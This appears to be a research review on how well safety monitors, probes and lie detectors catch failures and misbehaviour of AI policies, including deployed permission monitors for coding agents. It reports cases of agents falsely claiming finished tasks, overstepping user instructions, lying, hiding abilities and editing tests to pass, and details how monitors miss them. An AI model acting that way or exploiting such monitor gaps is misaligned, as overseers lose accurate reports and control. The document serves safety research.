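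New objects tip over in different ways, so these tests changed what the tray could recover from, but not the forces it could apply. Each new policy was also trained under the constraint. The split also doesn't separate the ban from the expert's abilities. If a driver with weak brakes slows down 50 metres from a wall, the leftover reward could be a penalty for hitting the wall or for being within 50 metres of it at 20 m/s. By Qadri and colleagues' lemma, both penalties explain the recordings equally well.

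### Stating the harm and the abilities

Engineers who can define harm don't need to infer it from an expert. In Sahin and colleagues' filter, the car fails when its centre of gravity crosses the edge of the track. The network that estimates the tube takes the track's shape and the available grip as inputs, so engineers can apply it to a car with different grip without retraining it. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) used this idea earlier for changes in how sharply a vehicle can turn.

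Sahin and colleagues compared this filter with one trained only for a grip of 0.92. The table gives the share of trials in which the car left the track.

| True grip | Filter trained only for 0.92 | Filter given the true grip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 56.7% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 53.3% | 0% |

The share of control steps in which the adaptable filter intervened was at most 2.2 percentage points higher than for filters trained separately for each level of grip. Each figure comes from 30 trials, and a filter that failed 5% of the time would have a 21% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. A full-size car also stayed on its track while a professional driver tried to drive it off, including when the filter's assumed grip was off by up to 0.12. Errors of that size had been mostly harmless in simulation.

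*CrossSafe* provides weaker evidence that describing an agent's abilities to a monitor helps. Its critic receives the position and speed of each part of the robot and takes into account how far each part is from objects in the scene. Tabbara and colleagues trained it on robots with six joints per arm and tested it on five unfamiliar robots, one of which had seven. On that robot, the full version slightly reduced collisions from 66.0% of episodes, while three versions without some of this information raised them to between 66.4% and 79.2%. Averaged over all five robots, however, the full version did no better than one of the reduced versions.

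To account for a new agent's abilities, engineers must first know them. They can measure a tyre's grip, but they may not know how firmly a new policy holds two boxes until it has lifted many pairs. They must also think of every harm. Sahin and colleagues' definition of failure ignores rollovers and tracks only the car's centre of gravity, so part of the car could leave the track without counting as a failure. Yang and Sibai note that safe behaviour can be easier to demonstrate than harm is to define, as with tailgating, which is a reason to keep learning some rules from people.

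### Changing the body and the policy separately

None of these experiments shows how often a passive alarm errs when its source and target have different abilities. Sahin and colleagues varied grip but used the same controller throughout, and their filter took part in the driving. Tabbara and colleagues varied the robot but kept the same planner. A better test would use a simulator like Qadri and colleagues', where researchers can compute each agent's true tube:

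1. Build three cars that differ only in how well they brake and turn, and train a weak, a competent and a strong policy for each.
2. Train a monitor on one policy in one car, and fix its alarm threshold there.
3. Let the monitor watch all nine combinations of car and policy without intervening, then repeat the process with each combination as the source.
4. Count false alarms and misses per episode. If a run ends in a crash, count it as a miss unless the alarm sounded before the car entered its own tube.

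If the error rates rise only when the car changes, the monitor has learned something about physical limits, and developers could keep it when they update the policy. If they also rise when a stronger policy drives the same car, the monitor has learned the source policy's habits or its lack of skill. Researchers should repeat the test with a monitor that receives each car's braking and turning limits as inputs. If this lowers the error rates across cars, developers could reuse the monitor on a new car once they had measured that car's limits.

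## Can a monitor recognise the mistakes of a stronger policy?

A stronger policy usually makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. A warehouse supervisor will notice when a robot arm drops a box, but may not notice when a more skilled arm stacks boxes neatly on a shelf too weak to hold them. Researchers can conveniently test this with language models by giving weak and strong models the same problems and having one monitor check all the answers. *Hard2Verify* did not answer this question, because each model in its comparison of solving with checking judged its own work.

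### Fifteen models check one another's answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models write answers and then check one another's. Fourteen were open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was GPT-4o. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on university subjects, and 901 questions that require reasoning about logic, short passages or graduate-level science. Every problem had a known answer, which the checkers did not see.

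Zhou and colleagues had each model answer each problem 64 times and measured its strength by the share it got right. They then selected eight of those 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. A checker read the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning and judged the answer correct or incorrect. To compare models fairly, the researchers counted missed errors only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each model.

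These results treat a correct answer as the positive class, whereas work on hazards usually treats the hazard as positive. The true positive rate is therefore the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, and 1 minus this rate is the false alarm rate. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and 1 minus this rate is the miss rate.

The errors of stronger models were much harder to catch. When checking mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, which solves more of the hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B does. Nearly every checker showed the same trend in all three subjects. False alarms became less common as the models being checked got stronger. Most checkers rejected fewer than 30% of correct answers, and the rate approached zero for the strongest of these models.

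A checker facing a strong model may therefore accept nearly everything, right or wrong. These checkers gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the results can't show whether they still ranked right answers above wrong ones and just needed a stricter threshold. Mistakes in the answer keys could also explain part of the rise. When a key is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the true answer, and a checker that accepts it is wrongly counted as missing an error.

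A higher miss rate doesn't always let more errors through. Suppose the weaker model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the checker misses 32% of those errors. The checker catches 34 and lets 16 through. If the stronger model gets 19 wrong and the checker misses 83% of them, about 16 still get through, but the checker catches only three. The number getting through stays about the same because the stronger model makes 31 fewer errors and the checker catches about 31 fewer.

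### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the kind of mistake that strong models make. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each picked from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. Because the solution contradicts itself, a checker can reject it without working out the correct answer, 13/18. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction to find.

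To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing conclusions. It found these surface errors less often in stronger models' answers. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since GPT-4.1-mini may overlook more contradictions in a stronger model's work. A more direct test would be to plant the same contradiction in answers from weak and strong models and compare how often checkers find it.

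### Harder problems and stronger checkers

False alarms depended more on how hard the problem was. Checkers often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when their own answer is wrong. In one case, a small Qwen model gave a probability of 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms involved this kind of mistake. Misses weren't consistently related to difficulty, except in two checkers that reason at length, which missed fewer errors on easier problems.

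Developers tend to give a stronger policy harder tasks. Its monitor may miss a larger share of errors on the old tasks but raise fewer false alarms. On the harder tasks, it may both miss a larger share of errors and raise more false alarms.

On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve them, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%. Zhou and colleagues also tried discarding the answers that checkers rejected. With the strongest models, this raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o had little advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

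The two long-reasoning checkers and a 235-billion-parameter model also missed more errors from stronger models. All of these systems are well behind the best of late 2026, so the trend is more likely than the rates to hold for current monitors.

### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's monitor has to judge whether a long series of actions had the intended effect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent says it has finished a task but the environment shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one.

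The main data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of each run with the required one to decide whether the run succeeded. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for claims of completion and found 616 false successes. People who read a sample of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

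Five language models then acted as judges, each using five different prompts to separate false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 64.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading runs without the closing message, and GPT-4o never exceeded 54.5%. A full specification of the task raised Sonnet's AUROC from 57.6% to 63.2%, but the other two judges given the specification improved less or not at all. Advani attributes the low scores to the judges taking confident wording as a sign of completion. They rated failed runs as much more successful when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

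Much simpler detectors did better. They count words and word pairs in the record of a run and pass the counts to a standard classifier trained on labelled examples. On tasks absent from their training data, two versions reached AUROCs of 84.9% and 82.5%, compared with 82.7% for a neural network with 184 million parameters.

Advani compares the methods when each flags 10% of runs. A detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. Converting the figures to false alarm rates per run removes this problem, and the detector still has a large advantage.

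| Share of runs flagged | Detector: false successes caught / false alarms | Best judge: false successes caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% / 1.5% | 6% / 4% |
| 10% | 72% / 5% | 13% / 8% |
| 20% | 89% / 15% | 25% / 16% |

Unlike the judges, the detectors had labelled examples and relied heavily on them. A detector trained on the airline domain and used on the shop domain, or the reverse, had an AUROC of at most 69.6%. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the AUROC to between 79% and 83%. If 7% of runs are false successes, a developer would have to check roughly 700 to 1,400 runs to find 50 to 100 of them.

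Changing the agent hurt detection less than changing the domain. Detectors trained on seven model families and tested on the eighth averaged up to 91.3%, although their training data included other agents' attempts at the same tasks. A harder test, closer to overseeing a stronger policy, applied detectors trained on two models from 2024 to the newer agents. The AUROC was at most 73%, but the benchmark had changed too, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the newer agents.

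Advani also reports that judges reached only 53.7% on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where coding agents operate personal apps. This is much weaker evidence against the judges. Every AppWorld run in that test had failed, and the runs differed only in whether the agent admitted it. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no each time and scored 50%.

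### Misses and false alarms for 22 monitors

An operator can't tell from an AUROC whether to expect misses or false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately for 22 language models. It uses 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one response that shows misbehaviour and one that is harmless. Some of the misbehaving responses contain insecure code or harmful advice. In others, the model abandons a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one, or exploits a loophole in how the task is scored. In most pairs, both responses answer the same request, so a monitor can't do well by reacting to the request alone.

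Miss rates per response ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). A yes-or-no monitor has no threshold for its operator to adjust, but the prompt can shift how suspicious a response must look before the model flags it. The table compares a prompt that asks only for a verdict with one that also asks the monitor to quote its evidence.

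| Monitor | Verdict only: misses / false alarms | With quoted evidence: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% |

Asking the first three monitors for evidence reduced misses by 4 to 11 points but increased false alarms by 12 to 22 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that a monitor told to find evidence over-interprets harmless text. For Qwen3-14B, asking for evidence reduced both misses and false alarms, so reducing misses does not always increase false alarms.

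These false alarm rates would be far too high for ordinary use. If one response in 1,000 were hazardous, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the simpler prompt would raise about 420 false alarms for every hazard it caught. Ordinary traffic should be easier to judge, however, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses come from situations designed to elicit misbehaviour.

Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour could make it worse at detecting another. After training on examples of insecure code, a small Qwen model no longer missed any insecure-code test cases, but it missed 86% of the cases in which a model exploited a loophole in a coding task. The benchmark varies the monitors and the misbehaviour, and it shows how much the choice of monitor matters. Because it doesn't vary the strength of the policy, it doesn't show whether a stronger policy would raise the miss rates.

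### Published rates from deployed monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for monitors that decide whether a coding agent may act without asking its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews the flagged actions. The second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it raised the miss rate on real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions from 6.6% to 17%.

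OpenAI's equivalent runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviews an action only when the agent, Codex, requests permission to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The table gives rates per action.

| Agent | Test cases | Number of cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
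| Claude Code | Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Real overstepping by the agent | 52 | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Codex | Requests that users had approved | not given | – | 0.9% |
| Codex | Invented overstepping | not given | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Invented cases of planted instructions | not given | 0.7% | – |

The 17% miss rate is the only one here that comes from real mistakes, and it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a more skilled agent might produce more of those.

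The low false alarm rates are better established, though a 0.4% rate gives a 33% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent checks. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by letting the agent look for another approach after a blocked action.

OpenAI's figure assumes that a request was safe if a user approved it, which is doubtful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among the usual permission requests. They refused it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Its 11% miss rate isn't an improvement on the earlier 17%, because the researchers chose obviously dangerous commands.

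Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But neither company's reports compare error rates on the same cases before and after an agent upgrade, although the agents have changed quickly. By November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) was testing Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

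Another OpenAI monitor reads whole coding sessions inside the company. According to IT Brief Australia, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by the company's own tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring, but the miss rate is still unknown because employees can report only what they notice.

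Many of the known misses have little to do with the agent's technical skill. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test built around such unclear permissions. The monitor let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, and the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Still, the results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they allow.

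### When monitor and policy share a blind spot

A developer can keep the monitor from falling behind by upgrading it along with the policy, or by using the same model for both. But two copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy and the monitor both answer a ten-option question wrong. If the monitor chooses at random among the nine wrong options, it will agree with the policy 11% of the time. If both learned the same misconception, it will agree every time and approve the error. An older model or one from another company might not share the misconception, but it may be too weak to follow the policy's reasoning.

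*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence from OpenAI's code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model that writes the code. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, however much computation it used. Its comments on Codex's code also led to changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written code.

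Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would bugs that are harder to find. The test may also understate the problem, because its bugs came from an earlier review model's comments that people had then confirmed. Bugs that both the earlier model and its users overlooked were therefore left out.

The same difficulty affects the most striking figures from Zhou and colleagues, because the checker that missed 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors was also a Qwen model, while the model whose errors it caught more often was a Llama. Shared training may explain part of that gap, but it can't easily explain the whole trend, which also appeared with checkers from other families. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found checking across model families particularly effective.

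### Looking at the environment instead

Some developers reply that a monitor doesn't need to be as intelligent as the policy if it can look at what the policy did. For example, a camera or a scale can show that a shelf is sagging, however cleverly the robot arm stacked it. In the code-review study, a reviewer that could read the whole project and run code caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. The checker for Codex can also run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, while the one for Claude Code relies on the user's messages and the agent's commands.

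False success is the clearest case for this approach. No judge could reliably tell from the record of a conversation whether a refund had gone through, but a database query would show this at once. In the telecoms domain of tau2-bench, where the simulated customer can check the outcome independently, false successes made up only 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline domain and 48% in retail. Advani treats the link between independent checking and fewer false successes as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one domain with such checking and it differs from the others in other ways.

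Giving a monitor more information can also make it less effective. When Anthropic let its monitor read the agent's explanations and tool outputs, the monitor performed worse on overstepping actions. The company withholds both, partly so that neither the agent nor text on a hostile web page can persuade the monitor to approve an action. By contrast, many of the later improvements against Apollo's attacks came from giving the monitor facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. A monitor probably benefits more from facts the policy can't alter than from a longer account by the policy of its own actions.

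Environment checks can also miss mistakes. A query can confirm that a refund was issued, but someone still has to know whether the customer was entitled to it. Software tests catch only the faults that the people who wrote them thought of, and agents that exploit loopholes may look for the tests. Many checks also come too late to prevent damage. For example, a scale on a conveyor can detect a crushed box only after the robot arm has crushed it.

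### Separating strength, family and tools

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the strength of the policy and of the monitor independently:

1. Choose tasks whose outcome a program can verify afterwards, such as changes to a database, and hide the program's verdicts from both policy and monitor.
2. Run weak, medium and strong policies from two model families on the same tasks. Keep the tasks on which every policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
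3. Have weak and strong monitors from both families give every run a score. Set each monitor's threshold for 1% false alarms on the weakest policy, and use that threshold for all the others.
4. Repeat the test with monitors that can query the environment.

If a monitor misses more mistakes as the policy gets stronger but its AUROC stays level, it needs only a new threshold. If AUROC falls too, the stronger policy's mistakes are harder to recognise. A fall mainly when the monitor and policy belong to the same family would suggest that they share blind spots. If the fall disappears once monitors can query the environment, developers could spend less on stronger monitors and more on giving monitors better access.

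Distinguishing a 20% miss rate from a 30% one would take about 300 failed runs from each policy. If a policy fails 2% of the time, collecting that many failures would take about 15,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulated environment.

Developers could start with a smaller test at each upgrade by running the existing monitor on the old and new agents as they do the same tasks. They should also have engineers check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed, much as Kiyani and colleagues' scheme rechecks a few confident verdicts. If one allowed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten dangerous actions.

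## Can examples made in advance replace the new policy's own behaviour?

Ten dangerous actions are too few to train a monitor, and a developer who waits for them has already deployed the new agent. Agents may also misbehave too rarely in testing to provide enough examples. According to *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9.38% of cases when it only had an incentive to lie, and in 87.50% when it was instructed to. At those rates, collecting 100 lies takes about 1,070 cases with only the incentive and 114 with instructions.

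Developers therefore make examples in advance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used GPT-4o to write whole conversations with either high or low stakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes recordings of coding agents exploiting loopholes. These were generated because researchers have had trouble obtaining natural ones.

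A monitor trained on examples made in advance may learn signs of how they were made instead of what makes them hazardous. The first conversations GPT-4o generated relied too much on particular words to signal high stakes. When Gemini and the other models in the incentive study lied without instructions, they used a narrower range of methods than when told to lie, with fewer omissions and fewer invented policies. In the warehouse, operators could drop boxes on purpose for the camera, but those drops may not look like the ones caused by a failing grip.

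### Some kinds of example cover others

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether examples made in advance can replace a language model's own behaviour. Kirch and colleagues trained linear and attention probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise eight behaviours. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that, in these tests, the method used to generate the training data mattered much more for some behaviours than for others, and most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response. A reader can tell from the text whether an answer contains a list, but not always whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake, because the words can be the same.

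Checkervarty's own experiments suggest a reason for the variation. Four language models wrote training conversations for three probes, which were meant to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that did what the user asked. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. For example, a reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing without good reason or by contradicting a document the user supplied. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind at a time and tested it on the others. The table gives the median AUROC across kinds, first for generated conversations and then for conversations from existing datasets.

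| What the probe looks for | Generated conversations | Existing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 98% | 87% |
| Harmful replies | 86% | 75% |
| Replies that follow instructions | 80% | 59% |

No kind was especially hard to learn by itself. A probe typically made half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 11 generated examples of the right kind. But for instruction-following, examples of one kind did little to improve the probe on the others, so a mixed set had to be about five times as large to have the same effect.

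Telling the generating models what kind of data to expect also helped. When they were given only the definition of instruction-following, probes trained on 590 of their examples had an average AUROC of 71%, compared with 98% for probes trained on the test distributions. A developer can describe the kinds of conversation a chatbot already has, but it is much harder to describe a strategy that a new policy has yet to develop.

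### Replaying a transcript through the model

Text from another source also lacks the internal computations a model performs when it produces its own behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* Their monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a code submission. Some monitors read activations from the original exchange, while others read activations from a replay of the same transcript with different formatting or an added system prompt.

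The monitors with the original activations outperformed the best replay by at most 1.4 percentage points of AUROC. Rewording the transcript lowered AUROC more, from 96% to 88% for Qwen3-14B.

A developer can therefore record a policy's behaviour and compute the activations later with little loss. But the transcripts in this experiment came from the model whose behaviour the monitor had to predict, so the result doesn't show that another model's transcripts would work as well.

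### Lies with and without instructions

Lies are the main test of whether probes can learn intent from prepared examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares lies a model was instructed to tell with lies it told without being asked. With instructed lies, the detector scored the deceptive response above the truthful response to the same prompt in 90% to 100% of pairs.

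| Policy | Unprompted lies, off-policy detector | Unprompted lies, on-policy detector | Unprompted lies flagged at the deployed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 61% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 72% | 2% |

Training the on-policy detector on the policy's own activations helped, particularly with the larger model. But a detector that misses 91% or 98% of lies is of little use as an alarm. The researchers hesitate to call the detector broken because the lies it missed were subtle, though an operator would still want to know about them.

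*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, while probes trained on instructed lies did less well on spontaneous ones. The probes trained on instructed lies also did no better than chance at identifying the type of deception. A few natural examples may therefore be more useful than many scripted ones.

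Good transfer between topics can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 100%. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

### Anthropic's study of models' own lies

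*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, tested whether training on a model's own lies, instead of scripted ones, would solve the problem. The researchers put open models into 12 settings designed to make them lie. In one, a model playing chess was told it would be deleted if it played too well. In others, a user stated a wrong opinion, or the model had to represent a company with something to hide.

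An answer counted as a lie only if it contradicted what the same model said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed each candidate with full information about the case. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. They trained the models on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half.

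For types of lie in the training data, the detectors' AUROC rose from 60% to 95%. For other types it levelled off at 70% to 75%, barely better than asking a model without this training. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught a model hiding its abilities. The exception was a detector trained on models denying they could make pictures out of text characters, which also recognised deliberately bad chess.

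So training on the models' own lies did not solve the problem, because detection still failed to generalise from one kind of lie to another, which is a separate difficulty. The study doesn't show how much the models' own lies helped with familiar kinds, because it has no comparison detector trained on scripted lies of the same types. Some of the models' own lies were also not spontaneous, since the instructions in some of the debate scenarios told the model to lie.

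Hopkins and colleagues report only AUROC, which says little about alarms at this level. Every lie that a monitor flags outranks every truthful answer that it doesn't flag, so

AUROC ≥ share of lies flagged × (1 − false alarm rate)

A detector that has an AUROC of 75% and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers could catch anywhere from 0% to 79% of lies.

### Labels and beliefs

The labels may explain part of the failure. GPT-5 reviewed them and changed about a quarter, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements. A model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be lying, or it may have been unsure and followed the last suggestion. If labels depend on quirks of each setting, a detector can learn those quirks, do well on familiar settings and fail on new ones.

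Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Hopkins and colleagues take up that paper's suggestion that role-play may change what a model believes, in which case contradictory answers in two settings aren't evidence of a lie. They also consider that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. If so, a detector that shares the model's weights could not learn to report those reasons.

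Even when a detector's training examples come from the policy it oversees, its performance depends on how they are labelled. *hacktrace* (2026) describes detectors trained on a Llama model's own attempts at programming problems, in which it often cheated by editing the tests. Detectors trained on labels of the cheating had AUROCs of 84% to 99.5%, while those trained on labels based on each attempt's outcome had AUROCs of only 45% to 70%.

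Monitors may be able to catch some lies without training. Qwen3-235B, the largest model Hopkins and colleagues asked to judge lies, scored 98% to 99% with simple prompts. Advani's judges did much worse on agents that falsely claimed success, and Qwen3-235B's result may not carry over to lies that leave no contradiction in the transcript.

### A probe that ranks lies backwards

Other studies also find that the kind of lie matters. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five types of true and false statements, including facts, definitions and logic. Each probe worked well on the other four types. But the probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 55%, on two kinds of lie: changing an answer to please a user, and telling the truth when the user has asked for falsehoods.

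A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all these kinds together did well on each of them. Hopkins and colleagues gained nothing from more variety, but the two results are compatible, because variety helped when the training examples included the kind being tested.

They also found that the angle between two probes' directions in activation space, adjusted for how activations vary in the test data, strongly predicted transfer, explaining 98% of the variation in AUROC. However, to measure this angle, a developer needs labelled examples of the new lies to train the second probe.

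Updating a model can also weaken transfer. In a related comparison, probes trained on ordinary statements were tested on answers meant to please the user. Their AUROC was 74% on Llama models before chat training. After chat training, it was 62% on the 70-billion-parameter model and 59% on the 8-billion-parameter one.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe for Mistral Small 3.1 on synthetic examples of lies and tested it on four other kinds. The table gives the results at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The false alarm figures are lower limits, calculated from the inequality above. The ceiling is the AUROC of a separate probe, which was trained on half of each test set and read the model's activations after a follow-up question.

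| Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies flagged | False alarms, at least | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about being human or an AI | 84% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 56% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong answers to questions about weapons and hacking | 31% | 76% | 59% | 82% |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 13% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

In the last row, the probe gave the truthful response the higher score in 87% of pairs. The ceiling shows that the activations contained a usable signal, but the probe had learned it backwards from the training lies. A developer could reverse the score, but only after collecting enough labelled examples to discover the problem. Using a shallower layer raised AUROC in the third row from 31% to 64%, but choosing that layer would also require labels.

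Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, offer a partial remedy that needs no examples of the new hazard. They had a small Llama model answer questions as honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and as deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They found the three main directions in which its activations differed between characters, and trained probes using only the activations' coordinates along those directions. This improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, although some probes did worse on the kind of data they were trained on. The study covers two models of at most 8 billion parameters and does not test an alarm threshold.

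### Robot monitors that read the policy's activations

Robotics researchers face the same choice between using a policy's own failures and using recordings made beforehand. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, used failures from OpenVLA itself, a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran it on five simulated tasks and covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a probe to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps.

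Within failed episodes, the probe's per-step AUROC was 97.2%. But the test episodes reused the training episodes' starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have recognised familiar situations. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it, AUROC fell to 68.9%. The policy was the same in both tests, so even training on that policy's own failures prepared the monitor poorly for failures with a different cause.

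They set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with a clear image. In those episodes, the alarm started 3.32 times per episode on average, although it was on for only 2.63% of steps. Some of these warnings may have been right, because the policy also fails with a clear image. Still, an operator would face several interruptions per task, and the study gives no miss rate at this threshold.

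Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, needed no failures at all. They passed recordings of successful demonstrations through a robot policy called π0.5 and trained a probe to estimate the share of the task remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. In use, the monitor compares this estimate with the share that should remain by then:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average duration)

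Here t is the time since the start. A robot that falls behind gets a positive score, and the alarm goes off if the score passes a threshold. The researchers tested this on 600 of the policy's own simulated attempts, half of them failures. They compared it with two versions of SAFE, a monitor that also learned from 300 failed attempts, and with FAIL-Detect's logpZO score.

| Monitor | Failures in training data | AUROC per episode | AUROC on new tasks | Failures caught with 5% false alarms |
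|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 300 | 93.0% | 89.6% | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 300 | 92.3% | 85.9% | 72% |
| logpZO | 0 | 90.4% | 63.4% | not given |

This is encouraging for examples made in advance, especially on new tasks. But the examples of failure helped SAFE catch more failures at the same false alarm rate, even though the AUROCs are close. The progress probe was also slow, and had caught only 19% of failures halfway through the episode. Because the comparison holds false alarms at 5%, it doesn't show whether a threshold set on demonstrations would keep them there.

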